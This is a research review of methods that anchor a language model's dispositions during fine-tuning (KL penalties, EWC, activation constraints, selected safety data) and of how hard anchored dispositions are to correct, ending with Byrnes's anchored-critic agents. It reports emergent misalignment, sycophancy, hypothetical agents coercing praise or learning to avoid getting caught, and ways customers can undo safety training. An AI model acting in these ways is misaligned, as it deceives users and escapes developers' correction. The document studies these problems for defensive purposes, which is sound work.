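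To test whether the KL penalty hinders harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task that changes the meaning of the operators. In one version, + means multiply and × means add, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2, which normally equals 10, becomes (4 × 2) + (4 ÷ 2) − 2, which equals 8. Plain fine-tuning reached 30.0% accuracy on this version and 34.3% and 37.7% on two harder ones. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm on ordinary arithmetic.

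In theory, the penalty should not cause a complete failure to learn. Suppose the loss and the penalty are both averages per token, and the original model is the first argument of the KL divergence. When only one token is correct, the best policy at a strength of 0.1 gives it a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 91%, even if the original model almost never chose it. Either training ended far from that optimum or the program scaled the two terms differently. If the scaling differed, the same nominal strength could be much less restrictive in another developer's code.

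The penalty did better on more realistic tasks. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered none of a set of reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Plain fine-tuning raised its score to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised it to 44.6%. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61.3% with β = 1. The penalty may allow a model to learn new knowledge but not a new meaning for familiar symbols, because in the second case the original model assigns very high probability to the wrong answer.

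### Adding selected safety data

The strongest alternative to the KL penalty in this study changes the training data rather than the loss. It first trains several misaligned models on fields other than the customer's. It then computes the prediction loss of the aligned model and the misaligned models on each answer in a large collection of good responses. If the loss is 1.0 for the aligned model and averages 1.6 for the misaligned ones, the example scores (1.6 − 1.0)/1.0 = 0.6. A model becoming misaligned would predict the highest-scoring examples worst, so training on them opposes that change.

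Kaczér and colleagues filtered out refusals, which made up many of the top examples and made the model's ordinary answers less coherent. Adding selected examples equal to 5% of the customer's data kept misalignment on general questions below 1.5% in all four fields. The model still learned the narrow behaviour about as well as under plain fine-tuning, and it also learned the redefined operators.

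The advantage of selected data over the KL penalty is less clear in a larger model with 32 billion weights. After medical training, misalignment on general questions was 7.9% with 5% selected data and 2.5% with the KL penalty. The penalty also did better in two of the other three fields. Increasing the selected data to 20% lowered the medical figure to 1.2%. The KL penalty produced far fewer incoherent answers in both models. In the 7-billion-weight model trained on medical data, 0.5% of answers to general questions were incoherent with the penalty and 10.6% with selected data.

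### What happens when the penalty ends

A penalty can keep a model in a state it would otherwise leave. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful data from a narrow field and compared harmful behaviour limited to that field with harmful behaviour everywhere. With a KL penalty, a model could learn the narrow version. But the general version reached a lower training loss for a given size of weight change, and it was more stable when they perturbed the weights.

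*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post on the same work, reports that the model reverted to general misalignment when training continued from the narrow version without the penalty. According to Kaczér and colleagues, very little unpenalized training was enough. We would expect this from the spring example, since nothing opposes the pull once the penalty is gone. A model that passes all of a fine-tuning service's safety tests after penalized training may therefore fail them after the customer trains it a little more on the same data elsewhere. The experiment does not show that later training on harmless data would have the same effect.

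### Which inputs the penalty covers

The KL penalty worked well for Kaczér and colleagues but hardly at all for Bach and colleagues. Both compared the new model with the original without using a separate set of safety prompts, so the training data probably explains the different results. Kaczér and colleagues trained on questions that the original model would have answered with good advice, so every harmful answer the model learned increased the penalty. Bach and colleagues used harmless data that gave the model few occasions to refuse, so lost refusals added little to the penalty.

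In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested a KL penalty computed on prompts separate from the fine-tuning data. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data did not preserve good behaviour on general questions and made it slightly worse. Giving them more weight helped but reduced how much the model learned from the medical data. Of the seven methods, DPO and a KL penalty on the same examples gave the best trade-offs between preserving good behaviour and learning from the medical data.

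Mixing in examples and penalizing divergence on them use the same prompts but train the model differently. An ordinary training example has a single target answer, and its loss keeps falling as the model assigns that answer a higher probability. The model can therefore memorise 300 answers without preserving the behaviour they represent. The KL penalty compares the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens with the original model's and falls to zero once they match, so it doesn't push the model to become overconfident.

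Azarbal and colleagues then tested how closely the prompts must match the disposition. They trained a model with 2 billion weights to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training data, users asked the model to confirm a proposed answer, which was always right. The model improved at mathematics but also became sycophantic, agreeing with users' false statements about mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it had the knowledge to correct them. Safety examples about greatest common divisors could prevent sycophancy on that topic, but examples about more distant topics could not.

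In this second experiment, a method close to A-GEM gave the best trade-off, and the KL penalty was also promising. Results varied widely across each method's six runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

A simpler experiment shows that it also matters how similar the protected behaviour is to the new training. The model first learned to assign colours to points according to a rule that depended on a trigger word. Further training reversed the colours when the trigger was a word for a positive emotion, and accuracy for every other category of trigger fell to zero. Azarbal and colleagues then added training examples with a single word from one other category. For most categories this restored the right colours only for that word, but an example string from the random strings, the category least like emotion words, also restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Words for negative emotions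 were the hardest to protect, even with more examples. A disposition may therefore need the most examples where the new training comes closest to contradicting it.

DER fits this account, since it stored harmful prompts and kept refusals even when the new data contained harmful answers. LwF on clean data is an exception, since it preserved refusals while measuring change only on mathematics problems, film reviews or code. The reason may be that holding thousands of numbers in a network's internal state in place restricts the weights more than holding a few likely outputs does. LwF also had the lowest mathematics score of any method in that comparison, which is consistent with a broader restriction. Kumar and colleagues' anchoring on random text, described earlier, likewise protected abilities that did not appear in the text.

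*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a weighted KL penalty only to safety-related tokens, so the rest of the response can change more freely. If the list of safety tokens is incomplete, the model can lose its safety disposition through changes to tokens the penalty doesn't cover.

### Combining weight and activation constraints

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining only weights or only internal activations leaves a way around the constraint. Take one layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W. For small changes, the output before any further processing changes by about

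WΔh + ΔWh,

where Δh is the change in the input and ΔW is the change in the weights. Holding W fixed leaves the first term, and holding h fixed leaves the second.

The first half of the argument holds only if the weight constraint leaves some weights free, as nearly all practical ones do. A layer's input h comes from the prompt and the earlier layers, so if every weight in the network stayed the same, h could not change for a given prompt. The second half is stronger, because matching activations on one set of harmful prompts does not determine how the changed weights will respond to a different set.

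Peng and colleagues' method has two parts, both based on measurements from harmful prompts. The first restricts weight updates to directions that barely change a layer's output on those prompts. For example, if harmful prompts activate only the first of a layer's two inputs, an update of (0.3, 0.5) to the corresponding weights becomes (0, 0.5). The layer's output on harmful prompts stays the same, and the second weight can still learn the new task.

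The second part uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues trained it on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model had refused. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the features linked to refusal near their original values on fresh batches of harmful prompts.

The experiments tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on film reviews, news classification and mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses to unseen harmful prompts. AsFT, an earlier method that keeps updates close to a safe direction, is the most closely related of the defences compared.

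| Model | Plain fine-tuning | AsFT | Combined constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 29.5% | 10.1% |

Average accuracy on the new tasks stayed within a percentage point of plain fine-tuning or exceeded it. Each constraint alone also reduced harmful responses, and the combination did best in every model, which supports the claim that they complement each other. But when half of the film-review data was harmful, the rate of harmful responses for Llama-2-7B rose to 30.8%. In a test of learning rates, the harmful response rate rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased to 0.0001, compared with 80% for plain fine-tuning. A customer who can choose the learning rate could therefore undo much of the protection.

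### Refusal is only one disposition

Nearly all these experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading models, and most trained a small set of added weights instead of changing the whole network. Kaczér and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once. For the same setting, two of their tables give different rates of misalignment on general questions after legal training, 2.21% and 2.96%. That gap is small compared with the drop from 25.29% under plain fine-tuning, but about as large as many of the differences between the better methods.

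The papers' measures also differ too much for their results to be compared. Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful unless the response begins with a listed refusal phrase, so a refusal in unusual words could count as harmful. The other groups mostly use language models as judges. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment itself depends on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. When the lengths were equal, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

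Preserving refusals does not guarantee that other dispositions survive. In Bach and colleagues' experiment, EWC cut Qwen2.5's average attack success rate from 36.7% to 17.4% but left its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, at about 38%. Developers can easily collect harmful requests and check whether the model refuses them. It is harder to collect prompts that test whether a model is honest with a user who wants flattery, or careful when it believes nobody will check its work, and a penalty that depends on such prompts can protect only the behavior they cover.

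## How hard an anchored disposition is to correct

An anchor preserves mistakes along with everything else. If a chatbot has learned to refuse harmless questions about medicines, developers have to train against the anchor to fix this. We can measure the difficulty by the reward, or the pull on a weight, that a given change requires.

### The price under a KL penalty

Suppose the reference policy answers a harmless question about medicines with probability p and otherwise refuses. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of answering by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward for answering. Answering and refusing are therefore equally likely when

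Δ = β ln((1 − p)/p).

Raising the probability of an answer further, to q, costs another β ln(q/(1 − q)).

| Reference probability of answering | β | Extra reward for even odds | Extra reward for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.84 |
| One in a million | 1 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

GX-Chen and colleagues give a general rule for any two responses and check it in a small simulation. One good response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a better one had 1.0 and −5.95. The rule predicts that the policy switches to the better response when β falls below the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the switch happened as β dropped from 0.15 to 0.10.

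Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the reward gap Δ needed for even odds here, but the available gap may still be too small. If a grader gives 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal, Δ cannot exceed 1. Even odds are then possible only if β is below 0.145 for the one-in-a-thousand answer, or 0.072 for the one-in-a-million answer.

A grader that makes mistakes gives a weaker incentive to correct the disposition, because the incentive depends only on Δ, the difference in average reward between corrected and uncorrected responses. If the grader approves 90% of the corrected responses and 20% of the uncorrected ones, Δ is 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested such graders on Python programming, using a model with 3 billion weights and no KL penalty. A perfect grader raised accuracy by 8.0 percentage points, and a grader with a Δ of 0.7 raised it by 5.8. With a Δ of −0.1, accuracy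 fell from about 13% to almost zero. The paper argues that without a penalty, training eventually reaches the same result for any positive Δ, so grading mistakes only slow it down. Under a KL penalty, they also change where training ends, because a smaller Δ produces a smaller correction.

If two responses get the same reward, no value of β helps to correct the model's preference between them. For example, a safety grader might give full marks both to refusing a question about medicines and to answering it carefully. The odds between the two responses then stay the same as in the reference model, however weak the penalty is, so developers have to change the grader.

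### The price under EWC

Under EWC, the spring formula shows how strongly new training must pull on a weight to move it a given fraction of the way to its new target. In the earlier example, the penalty was nine times as stiff as the new training, and the weight moved 10% of the way. Moving it halfway takes 9 times the original pull, moving it 90% of the way takes 81 times, and moving it 99% of the way takes 891 times.

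Behaviour can change before the weight has gone that far. Developers could correct the earlier chatbot, whose refusals depend on one weight, by supervised training on good answers. When the chatbot is as likely to refuse as to answer, this training pulls on the weight with a strength of 0.5. The last column of the table gives the λ at which the EWC penalty pulls back equally hard and stops the correction at even odds.

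| Original refusal rate | KL: extra reward for even odds at β = 1 | EWC: λ that stops the correction at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 72 |

A firmer disposition is harder to correct under the KL penalty but easier under EWC, where it takes a much larger λ to stop the correction. EWC's penalty is weaker in this case because a confident network has low Fisher information. This helps developers correct a firmly trained mistake, but it also leaves a firmly trained safeguard just as weakly protected.

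### What the prices leave out

Reinforcement learning can reward a corrected response only after the policy has produced one. If training samples eight responses per prompt, a corrected response with a probability of one in a thousand appears for about one prompt in 125, and one with a probability of one in a million appears for about one prompt in 125,000.

*Rate or Fate?* derives how fast the probability p of a correct response grows under GRPO with a perfect grader and no penalty. The speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, so learning is slow when the response is very rare or already very common, and it never starts if p is zero. The formula implies that reaching even odds takes about 12 times as long from one in a thousand as from one in ten, and about 375 times as long from one in a million. Finding a rare correct response can therefore be a bigger obstacle than the penalty, because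 starting from one in a million instead of one in a thousand doubles the penalty but multiplies the training time by about 32.

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the corrected behaviour avoids the search. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. They asked the models 550 questions at many points during training, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. When they fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training.

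The estimate for EWC assumes that a correction has to move the important weight, but training may instead change the disposition through weights with low Fisher values. In the earlier two-weight example, training with EWC learned 99% of a new task by moving the less important weight. Both corrections and harmful training can get around the penalty in this way.

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) found this tendency in small networks. As λ increased, a network learning a second task relied more on previously unused nodes and less on changing the old ones. The more similar the tasks were, the larger λ had to be for this to happen. If a network learns a correction in new nodes, the old disposition may remain, and later training could bring it back.

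Penalties on a model's internal features have also been circumvented. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier attempts to prevent misalignment during fine-tuning. One penalized features linked to misalignment, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. The other penalized a direction that represented an unwanted trait, but the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. The paper's own method removes the relevant directions, and misalignment did not return on a second pass. Because removal is a hard limit rather than a soft penalty, it would also block a correction along those directions.

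### The symmetry problem

Neither penalty depends on whether the change is an improvement. Kaczér and colleagues describe the KL penalty as "agnostic to the type of behavior change", and in their tests it blocked the learning of redefined arithmetic operators as well as emergent misalignment. If the anchor is flawed, the penalty preserves the flaw as strongly as it would preserve a good disposition.

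The equations in *Rate or Fate?* show the same symmetry over time. If b is the probability of a bad response and b_ref is its probability under the reference, the KL penalty changes b at the rate

−β b(1 − b) [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(b_ref/(1 − b_ref))].

The penalty pulls b toward b_ref. This keeps bad responses from taking over completely when the grader is misleading, but it also keeps them from disappearing when the grader is good.

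Bhatia and colleagues came close to directly testing how hard an anchored disposition is to correct. They had a language model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained a model once to prefer the supporting responses and once to prefer the opposing ones. On immigration, PPO with a KL penalty left the average probability of a supportive answer unchanged when the training favored support, and lowered it by only 0.02 when the training favored opposition. They attribute this mainly to the penalty, and lowering its coefficient, β, did allow larger shifts.

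The penalty is probably only part of the explanation. PPO learns from the model's own samples, which may rarely have expressed the opposing position. SimPO, which has no reference policy, also shifted the model's positions only modestly. DPO strengthened the position the model already favoured but moved the model only partway toward the opposing one, as we would expect if rarer behaviour is harder to reach.

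Since the penalty applies equally to corrections and errors, developers have to rely on the correction being stronger. Suppose accidental errors in the reward never exceed 0.2, while a deliberate correction can offer an advantage of 1. For responses that the reference model gives one time in a thousand, any β between 0.029 and 0.145 lets the correction make a good response appear more than half the time, while preventing errors from doing the same for a bad one. But developers seldom know how large the errors can get, and no such β exists if an error can be as large as the correction.

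### How easily trained dispositions reverse

The penalties treat all changes alike, but the network itself may resist some changes more than others. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are "elastic": further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned from predicting huge amounts of text in pretraining. In their theory, a small disturbance moves a model away from each of its training datasets by an amount inversely proportional to the size of that dataset. If the pretraining data were ten thousand times as large as the safety data, the model would move roughly ten thousand times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data. The result depends on an assumption about how responses are distributed in the data, which they did not check for real datasets.

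In one experiment, researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained later versions on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the responses of later ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but on safety data the difference for the two Llama 2 models was never more than 0.015. The loss also depends on how predictable the responses are, so it may have been lower simply because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

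The second test is more relevant to correction. Two models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The versions with more safety training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same happened when the models were trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The faster initial fall is unsurprising, since unsafe examples differ more from what a very safe model would write and so change its weights more, but this does not explain why the safest models ended up worse. In further tests, the initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

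Later evidence supports the theory only in part. The harmless examples with large gradients that Bach and colleagues identified moved models' outputs back toward those of the pretrained versions. But the gradients pointed toward the pretrained weights only in the final layer, and in different parts of that layer for different models. If the theory is right, a disposition that safety training added would be much easier to remove than one that pretraining instilled, with or without an explicit anchor.

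Further training can quickly reverse a disposition learned in a short fine-tuning run. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it on secure code, and after 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. When they trained it on correct health advice instead, 0.5% of its answers counted as misaligned after the same number of steps.

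The correction was less complete than it appears from those figures. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Training in an unrelated field may therefore have suppressed the spread of the misalignment without removing its source. Wang and colleagues caution that their result applies only to this type of misalignment. The disposition they corrected had also only just been trained.

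A fast correction can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign a misaligned model and even to prevent a second round of bad advice from misaligning it again. When the good and bad answers were of similar length, the second round did misalign the model again. Developers should therefore test a correction by trying to undo it with further training, as well as by asking the model questions.

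Changing a disposition may not require training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, changed the activity of single internal features in four open-weight models at runtime. This made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it returned misaligned models nearly to their original rates of such answers. Because the method does not change the weights, a penalty applied during training cannot counteract it, whether it makes a model more or less aligned.

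### Stiffness that accumulates

Under EWC, a disposition can become harder to correct with every task. Suppose each task adds a stiffness of 9 to the same weight. After one task, a pull of 81 moves the weight 90% of the way to its new target. After ten tasks the stiffness is 90, so the same pull moves it only 47% of the way, and moving it 90% takes a pull of 810. In online EWC, where old importance decays by a tenth with each task, the stiffness levels off at 90.

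*Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) points out that summed Fisher values can only increase, so training may become unstable at a large λ. In its experiments, averaging the values and capping them at 0.001 made larger penalties usable and reduced forgetting. A cap also limits how hard any single weight can be to correct. The review *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that, in 2018 experiments, EWC failed to learn new image classes as more data arrived, although accumulated penalties may not be the only reason.

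The separate penalties that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed for successive tasks can also partly undo a correction after it has succeeded. Suppose a weight has an anchor at 0 with a stiffness of 9, and a correction moves it to 0.9. If the correction adds a second penalty at 0.9 with a stiffness of 81, the sum of the two penalties is lowest at 0.81, and the weight will move back to that point during later training that does not involve it. If the Fisher calculation underestimates the weight's importance to the correction and sets the second stiffness to only 9, the weight will move back to 0.45. The single penalty that Huszár proposed avoids this problem because its anchor moves to the corrected value.

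### Loosening an anchor on purpose

Developers who plan a correction can loosen the anchor first. Ways of loosening it differ in how much else they expose to change and in how easily developers can restore the old protection.

| Action | What it frees | How to restore the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Lower β or λ | Every disposition the penalty covers | Raise the number again |
| Replace the reference policy | Any behaviour that differs in the new reference | Reload a saved copy of the old reference |
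| Exempt chosen prompts from the KL penalty | Responses to those prompts | Apply the penalty to them again |
| Refund the penalty for chosen responses | Those responses only | Stop the refund |
| Drop one task's importance values | Weights that mattered to that task | Add the saved values back |

Lowering the penalty strength is the simplest option but the least targeted, and its effect lasts only while the strength stays low. In the earlier example, a response with a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward advantage of 1 has an optimal probability of 95.7% at β = 0.1. If developers then raise β back to 1 and keep training, the optimum falls to 0.27%, so the penalty gradually undoes the correction.

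To keep the correction, developers can make the corrected policy the new reference. The penalty then protects the corrected behaviour, because returning to even odds would take a reward advantage of 3.1β in the opposite direction. The new reference also includes any accidental changes, so developers should test it as thoroughly as the original. Alternatively, they could correct the reference with supervised examples before reinforcement learning starts, which would avoid having to search for rare responses or lower β.

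Exempting some prompts from the KL penalty is more targeted, if developers can identify the right ones. For example, they could drop the penalty on harmless questions about medicines and keep it on requests for help with poisons. But a network responds similarly to similar prompts, so the penalty on the poison requests will partly hold back changes in the medicine answers. The correction may also still spread to requests that the model should refuse. If developers later restored the penalty with the old reference, it would pull the exempted responses back toward that reference.

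GX-Chen and colleagues developed a method called MARA that offsets the KL penalty for particular responses, instead of particular prompts, to keep a model's good answers varied. Among the sampled responses with rewards above a threshold, MARA picks the one that the reference policy considers most likely. It then gives each of the others above the threshold the chosen response's reward, plus β times the logarithm of how many times less likely it is than the chosen one under the reference policy. At the optimum, all the good responses are equally likely, while the penalty still applies in full to the bad ones.

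MARA compares good responses only with each other, so it would not help with a correction if the only good response were the rare one. Developers could adapt it by basing the reward bonus for a rare response on its probability relative to the flawed response. For a corrected response with a probability of 0.001, the bonus at β = 0.1 would be 0.69, which is exactly the reward advantage it needs to become as likely as the flawed one. Any real reward advantage would then make the corrected response more likely. This depends on a grader that reliably recognises the corrected behaviour, since a bonus for the wrong response would remove the anchor's protection just as effectively.

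With EWC, developers can drop the importance values for one task if they stored them separately. If each task has its own penalty, as in the original method, the anchors for the other tasks stay in place. But this targets weights rather than behaviour, so where tasks share weights, the penalties for other tasks may still resist the correction. Dropping the values does not itself change the disposition, which stays until new training moves the weights. Adding the values back later does not restore the disposition unless the old anchor is restored too.

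## Anchoring the desires of a brain-like agent

A chatbot's dispositions show only in its behaviour, and no separate part of the network holds them. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, studies what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical future AI that would have a separate part for its desires and learn roughly as he thinks the human brain does. Nobody has built one, so the case for or against anchoring its desires rests mostly on argument. Experiments have tested only parts of that case, in much simpler systems.

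### Two learning algorithms and a dilemma

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes two learning algorithms that run throughout the agent's life. One learns how the world works and finds plans that suit the agent's current desires. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala involves only this algorithm. The other adjusts desires to match a built-in reward function, which in people includes pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, this second algorithm makes you want to do it again. The desires are stored in the critic, which predicts how much reward a plan will bring, and the agent chooses plans that the critic rates highly.

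The more the second algorithm runs, the better the critic predicts the reward, including the reward's mistakes. If human feedback counts as reward, a capable agent could learn that kidnapping people's families is a good way to get positive feedback. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Developers could switch the second algorithm off at some point, but Byrnes argues that the agent's desires would then depend on what it happened to learn first, perhaps even on the random seed. He considers it a larger problem that the agent would have to apply old desires to situations and concepts that did not exist when those desires formed.

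### An anchored critic

A soft anchor would let the critic keep learning but pull it toward its early values. In temporal-difference learning, the standard method for training a critic, the critic gives each situation s a value V(s). It then compares this value with the reward r that follows plus the value of the next situation, s′. The difference is the reward-prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

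where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later reward. With an anchor at the early value V₀(s), the update becomes

new V(s) = V(s) + η [δ − k(V(s) − V₀(s))],

where η is the learning rate and k is the penalty strength. The value settles where the bracket averages zero. If T is the average of r + γV(s′), this gives

V(s) = (T + kV₀(s)) / (1 + k).

As in the one-weight spring example, the resting point is a weighted average, here of the early value and the later reward.

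The next table applies the formula to three plans. The agent learned early to like honest help and to dislike forcing people to praise it. Later it discovers a much better way of helping, which it had no early feelings about.

| Plan | Early value | Later reward | Value at k = 0 | Value at k = 1 | Value at k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help honestly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force people to give praise | −1 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
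| Help in the better new way | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The agent forces praise if the anchor is weak and ignores the better way of helping if it is strong. No value of k makes the agent choose the better way, because that option beats forced praise only if k is above 5 and beats ordinary help only if k is below 4. A large enough error in the reward also outweighs the anchor at any fixed k, much as heavy-tailed errors outweigh a KL penalty.

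The averaging also compounds over long plans. Suppose all the early values are zero, γ is close to 1 and a reward of 1 comes at the end of a chain of situations. Each step back from the reward divides the value by 1 + k. After ten steps the value is 0.39 at k = 0.1 and less than 0.001 at k = 1, so an anchor that looks mild for immediate rewards can almost prevent the agent from forming new long-term desires. Training the critic on the total reward that follows, instead of on its own next estimate, would avoid the compounding.

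At the resting point the prediction error is k(V − V₀), which is zero only if later reward agrees with the early value. *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation* (Kato and Morita, 2016) simulated a similar case, in which learned values constantly decay toward zero. The agent walked through seven states to a reward, choosing at each whether to go on or stay. Without decay, the values of going and staying both rose to nearly the full reward, and the agent began to dawdle. With a decay of 1% or 2% per step, the prediction error stayed positive and the agent kept reaching the goal quickly. When Kato and Morita switched off learning from prediction errors after 250 trials, the agents with decay slowed down sharply, while those without it barely changed. Similarly, an anchored desire that later reward has pulled away from its early value would stay there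 only as long as the reward keeps coming.

The pull may also act more often than the reward. If it acts at every step but the agent is in situation s on only a share p of steps, the resting point is (pT + kV₀)/(p + k). At k = 0.1, later reward has a weight of 91% in a situation the agent is always in and 9% in one that comes up one step in a hundred. Desires about rare events would therefore stay close to their early values, which protects them but makes them hard to correct. *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* includes a model of human learning with this kind of pull. After each trial, the values of all options except the chosen one decay toward 0.5, their starting value.

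### Why a critic needs a different penalty

A KL penalty compares probabilities, which suits a policy. A critic produces a single number for each situation, so the natural penalty is the squared difference between the new value V and the old value V₀. If we treat the critic's output as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between the new and old curves is exactly (V − V₀)²/(2σ²). Under the same assumption, EWC also works for a critic, and the Fisher information of a weight θ is the average of (∂V/∂θ)²/σ².

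*Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (Piché, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) tested a squared-error penalty on critics that learned to play video games. Such critics usually compute their training targets from a lagging copy of themselves, called a target network. The paper shows that this copy acts as a hidden penalty whose strength always equals γ, and that this penalty can push values away from the copy and make learning diverge. The paper therefore computes the targets from the current critic and adds an explicit penalty, (κ/2)(V − V_lag)², with an adjustable strength κ.

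The explicit penalty improved the scores of DQN, a standard algorithm, in all six Atari games tested. It improved a stronger version, Double DQN, in four games, though in Seaquest the average score fell from 10,638 to 7,124. It helped Rainbow, the most sophisticated algorithm, in two games and hurt it in one. The results of Piché and colleagues show that a critic can learn well under a penalty on its outputs, but not that the penalty preserves early desires, because the copy moved along with the critic and the tests measured only game scores.

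Developers could instead pull every weight of the critic toward its early value. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) does this for ordinary networks, using the untrained weights as the anchor, to keep the network able to learn. Weights that no longer affect the loss drift back to their starting values, where they can adapt quickly to a new task. In a critic anchored to an early trained state, the same drift would revive old desires wherever later rewards did not constrain them.

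### Byrnes's case against ordinary regularisation

Regularisation methods, such as early stopping and weight decay, keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The textbook explanation is that networks learn the simple, true pattern first and the noise later. Byrnes doubts that desires work like this, because the desire that developers intend may be no simpler than a similar bad one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the agent to model what another person believes, but getting caught immediately annoys that person, so Byrnes expects the agent to learn the bad version first.

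If he is right, an early anchor would preserve the wrong desire. The early value and the later reward would both favour not getting caught, so no weighted average of the two would favour honesty. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes raises the same doubt about locking in an agent's motives while it still earns approval by good means. He thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. This is the most serious objection to anchoring a critic, and experiments could test its claim about the order of learning.

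He has other reasons for setting aside the KL penalty used in RLHF. The penalty restrains behaviour, but a desire can exist before it has affected behaviour. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been. He also expects an agent would need unusual strategies to compete with dangerous AI systems, and a penalty on unusual behaviour would block those strategies. Anchoring the critic avoids both objections because it constrains the desires themselves and leaves the agent free to invent new plans. But it also doesn't limit what the agent does with a slightly wrong value.

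The 2026 notes restate the problem as two dilemmas. The first concerns the labels that tell an agent what is good or honest. If the agent keeps learning from them, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops, its growing understanding will change what the old lessons mean. The second concerns values such as the wrongness of torture. Leaving them open to change makes the agent's future aims unpredictable, while fixing them prevents moral progress and may make them brittle.

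A reader of the 2025 post pointed out that an agent can have both problems at once, so a soft anchor may not be the compromise it looks like. In the table above, the agent with k = 1 prefers forced praise and gives the better way of helping only half the value it deserves. Byrnes finds both sides of each dilemma intuitively unacceptable. If he has to choose, he leans mostly toward continued updating and unlocked values, partly because people already live that way. He hopes the agent would use foresight to preserve the values it considers important.

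An agent could do this by avoiding experiences that would change it, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so he won't get addicted. An agent that never forces anyone to praise it never learns how rewarding that is, so its critic never reaches the resting point in the table. An agent can also preserve bad desires this way. Lowering k would not help developers correct an agent that avoids the corrective experience.

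### Updating only in the right situations

A uniform pull resists every update equally, whereas Byrnes's examples limit only some updates. His most detailed example is human compassion. He suggests that the brain has innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people, and that it updates a learned model of what other people feel when these detectors fire. When nobody is there, the model's learning rate drops to zero, but the model keeps running, so thinking about a distant person's suffering still hurts. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though doing so would often benefit them. Byrnes offers this as a simplified hypothesis about the brain.

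A calculation shows how this differs from an anchor. Suppose the right value for a person's suffering is −1, people are present in 5% of the agent's experience, and the learning signal is zero the rest of the time. The designers later decide that −2 would be better and change the signal the agent receives when people are present.

| Method | Value at first | Value after the correction |
|---|---|---|
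| Constant updating | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Constant updating with an anchor at −1, k = 1 | −0.53 | −0.55 |
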